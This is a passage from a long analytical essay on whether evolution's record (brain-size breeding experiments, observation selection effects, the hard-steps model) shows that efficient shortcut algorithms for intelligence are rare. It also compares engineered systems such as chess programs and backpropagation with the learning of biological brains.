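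The benefit of a larger brain is less certain than the drawbacks. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the number test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, then found that large-brained males were faster to learn a route through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no such link in a test of 96 females, in which the researchers repeatedly swapped which choice earned food. By the fifth generation, the large-brained lines also had about 12 per cent more neurons. Because any difference in ability came with a difference in the number of neurons, the experiments don't show that either group had a better algorithm.

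*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* points out that every line changed within a few generations, which suggests that the necessary genetic variants already existed in the population. Wild guppies could therefore have evolved larger brains quickly but had not, presumably because the extra ability did not make up for the lost offspring. A mutation that improved learning without adding tissue would have avoided at least part of that loss.

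It is uncertain how far this applies to other animals. Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who helped develop the theory that larger brains require smaller guts, expressed concern in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* about extending the conclusion beyond guppies. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* describes a comparison of 100 mammal species that found no trade-off between brain and gut, although larger-brained mammals tended to store less fat. Different animals may therefore support a larger brain by reducing different organs.

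### Flies and wasps bred to learn

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for learning itself. They let the flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both jellies without quinine and kept only the eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter fruit between generations, so an inborn taste for either fruit would not have helped. Over 51 generations, the flies evolved to learn the association better.

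Flies bred to learn better were worse off in other ways. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) found that larvae from the improved populations did worse than larvae from control populations when they had to compete for limited food. Larvae don't choose where to lay eggs, so the ability put them at a disadvantage even though they weren't using it. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies bred for learning also died about 15 per cent sooner, and that flies bred for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young.

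Fly populations can evolve to learn less well when conditions change. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that populations that adapted to poor food became worse learners. The New York Times (2014) describes an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki kept flies in monogamous pairs, so that males no longer had to find and compete for mates. After a few dozen generations, the males were worse at learning.

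These results support the small-brain argument's premise that selection responds to the drawbacks of brains. They are less informative about whether better learning must always have drawbacks. A mutation that improved learning without any would probably have spread already, so the variants left for breeders to select are likely to have them.

*What are the costs of learning?* reports that parasitoid wasps bred to learn an association quickly lived as long and laid as many eggs as ordinary wasps. When the researchers stopped selecting for learning, the ability slowly declined, which suggests that it has a small, undetected disadvantage. Wild wasps had apparently not evolved this faster learning, perhaps because it rarely helped them. If so, even an improvement in intelligence that does almost no harm may fail to spread among animals that have little use for it.

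### Where greater intelligence pays

General intelligence is most useful to an animal that can act on what it works out. Hands let it make things, whereas an orca that thought of a spear couldn't make one. A long life gives it time to use what it has learned. In 2020 Jeremy Koster and colleagues compared hunters in 40 places and found that their skill typically peaked between the ages of 30 and 35. An animal that lives for a few weeks can't spend decades learning, however efficient its brain is.

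Language and social learning raise the value of intelligence further, because an animal can use others' discoveries. A comment in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* notes that before culture, each brain started learning from scratch, so a better learner benefited only from what it could find out in one lifetime. With culture, the same learner can build on thousands of years of other people's work.

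But the first animals with a talent for culture have little culture to learn. In 1996 the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed with a mathematical model that an ability to learn by watching others may be unable to spread while it is rare if it also has a drawback for its carrier. Suppose, for example, that a capacity for language reduces its carrier's number of offspring by 1 per cent, but also increases it by 10 per cent multiplied by the share of the carrier's companions who have the capacity. The capacity then has a net benefit only if more than a tenth of those companions have it. In a band of 30, the first carrier would need at least three companions with the capacity in order to benefit, and selection would usually remove the mutation before that many had it.

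A smaller fitness penalty would lower that barrier. If the same capacity reduced fitness by only 0.1 per cent, selection would favour it as soon as one companion shared it, such as the carrier's own child. The rarity of human-like intelligence may therefore show only that its benefits seldom outweigh a large penalty. Intelligence with a small penalty should be a net benefit in more ways of life, so its absence is a little more surprising than the absence of a second species with a brain like ours.

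Researchers disagree about what made large brains advantageous for our ancestors. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a model in which a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Energy that goes to the brain lets her learn skills that help her get more energy from her surroundings. An earlier version by González-Forero and Andy Gardner best matched human brain and body sizes when 60 per cent of the challenges were ecological, such as finding food alone, 30 per cent involved cooperation, and 10 per cent were contests between groups.

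In the newer version of the model, the brain expands as a by-product of selection for fertility. This result depends partly on the assumption that skill doesn't affect survival, which excludes the possibility that cleverer people were better at staying alive. The model also makes an adult's skill proportional to her brain mass once her skill stops growing. It can't show whether a shortcut would have spread, because the ability to do more with the same tissue can't evolve in it.

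### Christiano's argument about what evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher quoted in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for the abilities that made humans so powerful, such as technology, science and the accumulation of culture. These overlap only a little with the tasks a chimpanzee faces, so he thinks we should not be surprised if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at them.

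According to *Changing selection pressures argument*, Christiano uses a change in selection pressures to explain how humans became so much better at science than chimpanzees in only a few million years. At some point, our ancestors began to benefit from culture or technology, and selection started to improve abilities it had previously neglected. He thinks AI probably won't make a similar sudden leap, because developers will select for useful abilities all along.

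Ngo questions whether such simple changes to chimpanzees existed, and whether AI developers would find all the equivalent ones. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thinks they probably existed. The commenter says evolution missed them because it favours changes that increase fitness immediately, and culture at first does not. Boyd and Richerson's model gives a reason for this delay in culture's benefits, but nobody has identified the changes that would make a chimpanzee a better inventor.

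If Christiano is right, evolution spent very little time selecting for algorithms that are good at science. Stone tools are at least 2.6 million years old, or roughly 100,000 human generations. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage takes about 2,000 generations to spread, so some 50 could have spread one after another, or more if they spread at the same time. Those 2.6 million years are enough to improve an existing brain considerably, but they are far fewer than the 500 million years people often cite.

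His argument applies only to the first pressure. It explains why a chimpanzee might not have become cleverer, but a chimpanzee that could do everything it already does with a tenth of the neurons would still have saved energy. The simple changes he has in mind would also make an animal cleverer. A chimpanzee that could do science would still have a third as many neurons as a person, which is too many to count as a shortcut.

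### What a shortcut would do in an ordinary animal

The two pressures would leave different evidence. If an efficient general learning algorithm arose in a small mammal that had no use for mathematics, selection could keep the algorithm and shrink the brain until the animal was about as clever as before. The result would be an ordinary mammal with remarkably few neurons. With a few billion neurons, the same algorithm might match a human, but the mammal's descendants would not necessarily evolve a brain that large. The energy saving would make selection likely to keep the algorithm, but it would not make it likely that we would see a small-brained animal that reasons like a person.

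Lineages lose brain tissue when they can manage with less. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* finds that brain mass fell along several branches of the primate family tree. According to the study, the small brain of *Homo floresiensis* could fit that pattern if the species descended from an early, small-brained human species and weighed between 16 and 24 kilograms. But a smaller brain is evidence of greater efficiency only if the animal kept its abilities, and fossils rarely show that.

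Flying birds are a better test of the second pressure, because they have to carry their brains as well as supply them with energy. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, a little over 1 per cent of its body. Halving it would lighten the bird by about 0.6 per cent. With wings of the same size, the power needed to stay in the air rises slightly faster than weight, so the raven would save nearly 1 per cent of that power on every flight. In 2016 Orsolya Vincze reported that birds that migrate further tend to have smaller brains for their body size. Weight and energy could explain this, but it may also be that birds that stay for the winter need to be more inventive.

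Birds have evolved under this pressure for more than 100 million years, and their adaptations to it include smaller neurons that use less energy. If evolution could have found an algorithm that needed a tenth as many neurons, flight would have made it unusually valuable to birds, even if they had no use for greater intelligence. But birds seem to have less than a tenfold advantage over mammals in intelligence per neuron, if they have any. This is better evidence against shortcuts than the absence of clever bees, at least for algorithms that save neurons in brains the size of a bird's. It is weak evidence against algorithms that start to help only in much larger brains.

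A shortcut would also reduce the energy needed for greater intelligence. If it cut the number of neurons required tenfold, a human-level mind would need only about a third more neurons than a rhesus macaque has. If a monkey's brain uses 8 per cent of its resting energy, a brain a third larger would raise its resting energy use by less than 3 per cent. Cleverer monkeys would not need to gain very much from their intelligence to make up for that, and they have hands, live in groups and often live for decades. Monkeys that already had most of the algorithm would therefore be good candidates to show greater intelligence, though they would still face Boyd and Richerson's problem of having little culture to learn from at first.

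### Whether human brains have shrunk since the Ice Age

Human brains may have become smaller in recent millennia, while people were developing farming, cities and writing. If so, our species could be an example of selection reducing the amount of brain tissue that intelligence requires. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease at about 10 per cent, or 100 to 150 millilitres, over the past 10,000 years. According to *Shrunken Social Brains?*, a reduction in body size cannot fully explain the decrease.

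In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva and colleagues (2021) tried to date the decrease by using a statistical method to find shifts in the trend across 987 fossil and museum specimens. They found that the increase in brain size sped up about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and that the decrease happened only in the last 3,000 years. They suggested, partly by comparison with ants, that people who can rely on the knowledge of a large group may need less brain of their own.

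Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the same data and found no such decrease. Villmoare said in a statement from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, that human brain size had not changed in 30,000 years. More than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, leaving few from the period when the change was supposed to have happened. When a sample is this uneven, a method that looks for a turning point can easily put it in the wrong place or find one that isn't there.

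Older skulls provide some evidence for a decrease. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) gives an average of 1,499 millilitres for 29 skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. If brain sizes varied as much then as they do now, with a standard deviation of about 130 millilitres, chance would make that average wrong by more than 50 millilitres only about one time in 20. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of 100 to 150 millilitres. But men's brains are larger on average, so a collection with too many men could produce much of the difference, and 29 skulls may not represent people across the world.

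*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* suggests that modern people began to think by breaking the world down into mental symbols and recombining them, and that brains became smaller after they adopted this "symbolic algorithm". This would be an efficiency gain in our own lineage if the new way of thinking allowed brains to shrink. The timing alone doesn't show that it did, because diet, climate and ways of life changed over the same period. A 10 per cent smaller brain would save about 2 per cent of an adult's resting energy use, which is enough for selection to favour but far too little to count as a shortcut.

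## What observers can infer from their own evolutionary history

Anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Among a thousand planets with life, intelligence might appear on 900 if it evolves easily, or on only one if it is very hard to evolve. In both cases, every civilisation that investigates its own past finds that intelligence evolved. In the second case, the inhabitants of the one planet with intelligence could easily conclude, wrongly, that evolution is good at producing it.

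This bias is an observation selection effect, which arises because observers can only look back on histories that produced observers. Evolution's success in producing us is one reason to think it searches algorithms well and would therefore have found a shortcut if one existed, but the selection effect weakens that reason. It also affects the last part of the discovery probability, q, which is the chance that we would be in a position to see the result.

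Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar. We can reasonably infer that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would not expect to find it on Earth. We cannot infer the same about intelligence, because we would find it in our own history however hard it was to evolve.

### From evolution to artificial intelligence

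*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) applies this point to an argument by Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, can probably produce it too. In one version, evolution's success suggests that a good algorithm for intelligence is not very hard to find by any method. In another, engineers could rerun evolution on a fast enough computer. Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to reach. But our existence can't show that it wasn't, because we would be here even if only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produced intelligence.

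Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution performed, 10⁴¹ FLOP, covers one planet. If only one in a thousand planets with life produces intelligence, an engineer who copied evolution would have to run it about a thousand times on average, which would take 10⁴⁴ FLOP. The single-planet figure is therefore a safe upper limit on the computation AI could need only if Earth was not unusually lucky.

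The difficulty of evolving intelligence has two opposing implications for whether efficient shortcuts exist. If Earth was extremely lucky, evolution searches poorly, q is low, and evolution's failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. But intelligence might be hard to evolve because workable algorithms are rare, which makes an efficient one less likely to exist. If intelligence evolves easily, the failure is stronger evidence, but there may also be more algorithms to find.

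### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers in your reference class, a group such as "humans" or "intelligent beings". After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 per cent of people are. If you find yourself in one of those rooms, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.

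The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the further assumption that your existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because 100 times as many people exist if the coin lands tails. Your room number favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails are then equally likely.

Under SSA, with intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every member of the class evolved somewhere. Under SIA, it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times as likely as the alternative, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars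 against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, though. If intelligence appeared quickly wherever it could, few observers would find themselves on a planet that had taken 4.5 billion years to produce them. A civilisation might also run computer simulations containing conscious observers. A few civilisations could then produce most of the universe's observers, so SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

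SIA also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Its conclusion about evolution hardly depends on what biologists find, which is uncomfortable for a claim about biology. The evidence matters more under SSA, but SSA's answers depend on the choice of reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

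### Why other lineages are better evidence

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the most useful parts of the evolutionary record are those that our existence did not require. Suppose you think it equally likely that sonar exists on 1 per cent of planets with observers and that it exists on all of them. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Our ancestors did not need bats, so the selection effect does not explain why bats and their sonar are here.

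Shulman and Bostrom use clever animals in the same way. The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. We last shared an ancestor with crows about 300 million years ago and with elephants about 100 million years ago. All three lineages evolved complex learning and memory, and some of their members use tools. We would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so getting from a simple nervous system to complex learning and memory probably did not take extraordinary luck.

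*The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* uses similar reasoning to look for the step that makes civilisations rare. It concludes that this step probably does not lie between early animals and dolphins, and tentatively places it before the central nervous system evolved.

But these lineages could share some of our luck. Eyes evolved separately in many animals, yet they all rely on opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. That ancestor's nervous system may likewise have had some improbable feature that made large, clever brains possible later. The asteroid impact that killed the large dinosaurs may have opened the way for elephants and crows as well as for us. The lineages could also differ from ours in ways that their behaviour doesn't reveal. A chess program beats people at chess but can't easily learn anything else, and an octopus's brain might be similarly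 hard to develop into a human-level one.

These animals also don't show how hard the last stage was, because none of them reached human-level intelligence. Shulman's slides leave three possibilities open: the whole path was fairly easy, the step from clever animals to humans was hard, or the early nervous system was unusually easy to extend.

Clever animals have evolved repeatedly, which suggests that evolution is reasonably good at finding designs that develop from ordinary nervous systems. This raises q for a shortcut algorithm of that kind, but not for one that needs a different sort of nervous system.

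### Two routes to an observer

Suppose evolution can reach human-level intelligence by two routes, either enlarging an ordinary brain or finding a shortcut that works in a small one. Suppose also that the first species to reach that level by either route takes over the planet and prevents any other from reaching it. When members of that species later ask why they have the kind of brain they do, part of the answer is that evolution completed their route first.

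This report's own example has a million planets that all stay habitable for the same length of time. The large-brain route would on average take 100 times as long as a planet stays habitable, so it succeeds on about 1 per cent of them. A shortcut, if one exists, has its own constant chance of appearing in any given period. Every civilisation has the same number of people. We start with even odds that a shortcut exists, and then learn that we have large brains.

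| Speed of the shortcut route | Large-brained civilisations | Small-brained civilisations | Chance of a shortcut under SSA | Chance of a shortcut under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut exists | 9,950 | 0 | – | – |
| A tenth as fast as the large-brain route | 9,945 | 995 | 48% | 50% |
| Equally fast | 9,900 | 9,900 | 33% | 50% |
| Ten times as fast | 9,470 | 94,700 | 8% | 49% |

Under SSA, with all civilisations in the reference class, our large brains are strong evidence against a shortcut that evolution finds quickly. If one existed, about ten civilisations in eleven would have small brains, and we would probably belong to one of those. But our brains are hardly any evidence against a shortcut that evolution finds slowly. We can infer only that evolution probably did not take much longer to enlarge brains than it would have taken to find the shortcut, which could still be a thousand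 times more efficient to run.

In this example, q is the chance that the shortcut finishes first:

q = shortcut's rate ÷ (shortcut's rate + large-brain route's rate)

How much computation the shortcut saves does not appear in the formula. It matters only if it affects how quickly evolution gets there.

Under SIA, our large brains are even weaker evidence about whether a shortcut exists. A shortcut would add many small-brained civilisations, but mostly on planets that would otherwise have had none. The number of large-brained civilisations would barely change, so observers like us would be almost as common with a shortcut as without one. If intelligence evolved on nearly every planet, small-brained species would arise on planets where large-brained ones would otherwise have evolved, and SIA and SSA would lead to almost the same conclusions.

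Under SSA, the answer also depends on whether small-brained thinkers belong in our reference class. If only large-brained observers count, we learn nothing from finding that we have large brains.

Evolution may well reach intelligence sooner through large brains than through efficient designs, because it can enlarge a brain in small, useful steps. The first species to ask whether efficient shortcuts exist could therefore have a large brain even if efficient designs were common, as long as those designs were harder for mutation and selection to reach.

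### If a small-brained species had come first

The example is only about who asks the question. The small-brain argument also relies on the rest of the animal record, where nobody has found a bee or a crow that thinks like a person. That evidence is free of the bias only if such an animal could have evolved without preventing us from existing.

An earlier small-brained species with tools and technology might well have prevented humans from evolving. *implication of our technological species being first and early* describes how the first technological species on a planet could stop others from evolving, either on purpose or by damaging the biosphere so badly that no others appear. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives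 before humans drove the others to extinction, though researchers still debate whether modern humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

If the first technological species usually takes over, we could never have found an older rival on Earth, because its members would be asking this question instead of us. A younger one has had little time to evolve, since our species has existed for about 300,000 years, less than a thousandth of the time since the first nervous systems appeared. We should therefore expect to find no second technological species, whether or not shortcuts to intelligence exist.

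Shulman and Bostrom note that an intelligent species that couldn't manipulate its surroundings well might not keep others from evolving. An animal the size of a bee, for example, could probably never tend a fire or work metal. Even if it had reasoned like a person for a hundred million years, apes might still have evolved, and we would now be able to observe it. So the selection effect does little to explain the absence of insects with human-like intelligence, and their absence remains good evidence against shortcuts that evolution could have reached and that would fit in an insect's brain.

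If evolution had found a tenfold shortcut, a monkey species could have had human-level minds as well as hands, and might have become the first technological species. The selection effect therefore most weakens the evidence against modest shortcuts.

Evidence from less intelligent animals avoids most of the problem. A squirrel-sized animal as clever as a chimpanzee would have been no threat to our ancestors, so our existence does not guarantee its absence. Comparing birds with monkeys, neuron for neuron, is more useful for the same reason, since our existence did not require either group to be inefficient.

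An earlier competition between nervous systems could still have affected all these animals. Shulman and Bostrom describe how the first workable nervous system might have filled every niche that a better one could have used. A new design, while still crude, would then have had to compete against animals that selection had refined for millions of years. If this happened more than 500 million years ago, later species never had a chance to evolve the alternative. They add that engineers could get stuck in a similar way but are better able to switch to a new approach.

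The record may also be incomplete. Mills and colleagues point out that an industrial civilisation from tens or hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no traces that geologists could recognise today, though there is no evidence that one existed. A small-brained species that made only wooden tools and died out long before us would have been even harder to detect.

### Hard steps and the timing of our arrival

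When humans appeared may show how much luck the evolution of intelligence required. The physicist Brandon Carter (1983) noticed that humans took about as long to appear as the Earth was likely to stay habitable, to within a factor of a few. He saw no reason why the usual time for intelligence to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If the usual time were much shorter, we should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that the usual time is probably much longer, and that we live on one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved in time.

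In the model that grew out of this argument, evolution has to pass a few hard steps. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". Hanson compares the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Suppose three of the locks would normally take one hour, ten hours and 100 hours. If we hear only about people who opened every lock in time, all three will seem to have taken about 20 minutes or less, so we can't tell from those times which lock was the hardest.

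Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives a formula for when each step should happen on a lucky planet with n hard steps:

expected time of step m = m × habitable lifetime ÷ (n + 1)

With four hard steps and a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years, the last step should come at about 4.6 billion years, close to the Earth's present age. If humans are that last step, the other three are equally likely in the model to have fallen at any time before us. The chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million years, since about when our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, is then roughly 0.4 per cent. For the last 500 million years, it is about 30 per cent. So our route from early brains to human ones probably included at most one or two hard steps, counting the arrival of humans.

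We can infer much less from the model about routes that evolution did not complete. Suppose a shortcut needed a hard step of its own that would take 100 billion years on average. The chance of that step happening in the past 500 million years would be about 0.5 per cent, so its absence would be almost no evidence that it was impossible. We know that evolution completed the hard steps on our own route only because we would not exist otherwise.

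Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They argue that a trait can appear to have evolved only once because other lineages that had it died out, or because the first species to evolve it left no room for others. They attribute our late arrival to changes in the environment. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, for example, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues offer their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have disproved.

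In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson objects that the alternative to hard steps does not explain why the major changes in life's history are fairly evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them are similar to the time the Earth has left. Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays. When he adds 1.5 billion years of delay to the model, the best fit drops from four hard steps to two or three. But he still counts the combination of traits that sets humans apart as an unlikely step, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Oxygen can't easily explain why such a species took until now to appear.

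The dispute affects different parts of q. If Watson is right, human-level intelligence needed luck even after large animals existed, and evolution would probably have missed another design that needed as much luck. If Mills and colleagues are right, evolution is better at finding new designs than the hard-steps model suggests, so P(found) could be fairly high. But they explain why successful designs appear unique by pointing to extinction and to early arrivals keeping out later ones, both of which lower the chance that a shortcut would have survived for us to see.

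Astronomers may be able to test part of this. Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres like ours to be very rare, because oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was probably a hard step. Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding many of them would suggest that evolution needed less luck to produce oxygen, but it would not show how easily evolution finds a better algorithm once animals have brains.

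## What engineered systems do that brains do not

Researchers have been designing learning machines since the 1940s, so engineering is a second outer search. It has been far shorter than evolution's, but engineers can keep working on a design that gets worse before it gets better, and their parts switch about a million times faster than neurons fire. If engineers have already found an algorithm that does what a brain does with much less computation, evolution's failure to find one is weak evidence against shortcuts.

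### Arithmetic and chess on weak machines

In 1946 the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, could do about 5,000 additions a second. It had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, while a fruit fly's brain has well over 100,000 neurons. A person, with 86 billion neurons, needs several seconds to add two ten-digit numbers on paper.

Chess is a harder case, because early AI researchers expected that a machine would need something like human thought to play it well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* tested how little hardware a later program, Stockfish 8, would have needed to match him. It limited how many positions the program could examine per game, ran about 10,000 matches against slower versions and older programs, and converted the results into processor speeds. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's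 level at about 68 million instructions a second, which was within reach of an ordinary 1994 desktop computer that could run 70 million.

If an instruction roughly equals a FLOP, that is about 15 million times less computation than a brain performs. The result is an estimate, because the simulated machine may have had more memory than a real one of that age. But in 2009 a chess program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, so strong chess does take far less computation than a brain performs.

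These algorithms prove that shortcuts exist for some tasks that people find hard. They work because the rules are complete and exact. A chess program can compute the position that follows any move and check whether either side has won. A monkey deciding whether to challenge a rival has no such rules, and neither does a person choosing a career. Stockfish also needs little computation to run, but its programmers spent years testing small changes over millions of games, on far more hardware than a 1994 desktop.

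Engineers also cannot easily build an efficient general mind by combining efficient narrow programs. If half of the brain's computation went on tasks like chess, and new algorithms did those tasks with no computation at all, the total would only halve. For a tenfold reduction, narrow algorithms would have to replace at least 90 per cent of the computation, and something would still have to handle the tasks for which nobody had written a program.

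It is also easy to explain why evolution didn't find these algorithms, since multiplying large numbers didn't help any animal leave more offspring. So the algorithms show that q can be close to zero for a task that didn't help animals reproduce, which even supporters of the small-brain argument can accept.

### Backpropagation, step by step

Learning algorithms are more directly relevant to general intelligence. Nearly all the strongest AI systems learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to a mistake.

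Take a chain of three units with an input of 1 and connection strengths, or weights, of 2 and 3. The middle unit has the value 1 × 2 = 2, and the output is 2 × 3 = 6. If the right answer is 5, the output is too high by 1. Backpropagation then does the following:

1. It multiplies the error by the value that the last weight received, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. This is the last weight's share of the blame.
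2. It sends the error backwards through the last weight, so that an error of 1 × 3 = 3 arrives at the middle unit.
3. It multiplies that error by the original input, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. This is the first weight's share.
4. It reduces each weight by a small fraction of its share. With a fraction of one hundredth, the weights become 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls to 5.87.

A large network repeats the same steps through many layers. Each weight changes according to one rule:

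change in weight = −(step size) × (error at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

The backward calculation takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, however many weights the network has. Changing one weight at a time and measuring the effect on the output would instead take a billion forward calculations for a single update to a network with a billion weights.

Sending the error backwards is the hard step for a neuron. In the example, the error had to pass back through a weight of 3, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction, and the sending neuron cannot detect the synapse's strength. A separate return connection would need to keep matching that strength as both changed. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, raised objections of this kind in 1989.

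*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning methods, lists this among six obstacles. Another is that each synapse needs an error signal that depends on events far from it. Neurons also send all-or-nothing spikes, which have no smooth slope for calculating small corrections. The backward step cannot start until the forward one has finished, and every unit has to store its activity until then. When the task unfolds over time, the network has to work through the whole sequence in reverse. A neuron might well be responding to something else by the time the error signal reached it.

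### One weight used in many places

Engineered networks also share weights. Suppose a network looks for vertical edges in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, using a detector that covers three pixels by three. The detector has nine weights and fits into the picture in 9,604 positions. A convolutional network uses the same nine weights in every position, so training on an edge in one corner improves its detection of edges everywhere. With separate weights for each position, the network would have 86,436 weights, and each detector would have to learn about edges from its own small patch.

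Language models share weights too, by applying the same ones to every word of a text. Developers also run many copies of a model on different data at once and then combine what the copies have learned, whereas two people can't merge their synapses.

Sharing reduces the memory and experience a network needs, but not the computation needed to run it. The edge detector still does 86,436 multiplications per picture. Needing less experience could reduce the total computation that learning takes, but sharing alone would not reduce the computation required for each second of thinking.

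*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) points out that exact weight sharing would require many neurons to hold identical weights, and that there is no evidence they do. They might come close. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021), sideways connections let groups of simulated neurons share their activity during a phase resembling sleep, which made their weights more similar. These networks performed about as well as convolutional ones. Another solution is to shift the images so that each detector is exposed to every part of them, and an animal's eye movements may already do some of this.

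### Whether brains approximate backpropagation

Neuroscientists used to take these obstacles as evidence that the brain learns quite differently. In 2020 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues argued that the brain could approximate backpropagation. Feedback connections are common in the cortex. If feedback slightly changes a neuron's activity, that change could serve as the error, and a synapse could detect it locally.

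Researchers have tested many approximations to backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The simplest, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. It works well in small networks because the forward weights adjust until the random feedback is useful. On ImageNet, however, Al Mubasher and Awad report that it reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Methods in which the backward weights learn to match the forward ones did far better. Weight Mirror had an error rate of 23.4 per cent, against 22.9 for backpropagation, and a version of Product Feedback Alignment had an accuracy of 69.3 per cent, against 69.7.

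So exact copies of the forward weights are not essential. But these methods still send errors back through the layers, and the tests used convolutional networks, which share weights. Learning rules that use only the information available at each synapse have not reached this scale. Dendritic Localized Learning, one of the best, has been competitive only on smaller image datasets.

The brain may keep its error signals in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) write in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* that a neuron could represent its own activity in the cell body and a prediction or target in a dendrite. Nearby synapses could then learn from the mismatch. They think such compartments are necessary for powerful learning that is fully local and needs no separate backward phase. *Cellular and subcellular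 specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a simulated network of this type, in which each dendrite computes an error as the difference between excitation from higher layers and inhibition from its neighbours. The network was able to adjust the right synapses across several layers.

An experiment in mice now provides some evidence that brains send individual neurons their own corrections. MIT's *neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals we learn* explains that many neuroscientists doubted living tissue was precise enough to do this. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) let mice earn rewards through the activity of two intermingled groups of four or five neurons. The researchers chose which group helped earn the reward and which hindered it, so they knew what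 correction each neuron should receive. Signals in the dendrites differed between the groups as expected. This is hard to reconcile with a single reward signal broadcast to the whole brain, but it doesn't show that the brain passes errors accurately through many layers.

If the brain approximates backpropagation, evolution produced a version of it before engineers did, and Cannell is right that the two searches converged. If it doesn't, engineers have a general learning algorithm that evolution did not produce, perhaps because cells could not run it. We could then learn nothing from evolution's record about shortcuts that depend on backpropagation. In either case, we still wouldn't know whether backpropagation needs less computation than the brain's own learning rule.

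### Frontier systems and a human lifetime

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, suggested in 2023 that it may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. Large language models then had at most about a trillion connections, and a human brain has at least a hundred times as many, but the models stored far more facts than any one person knows.

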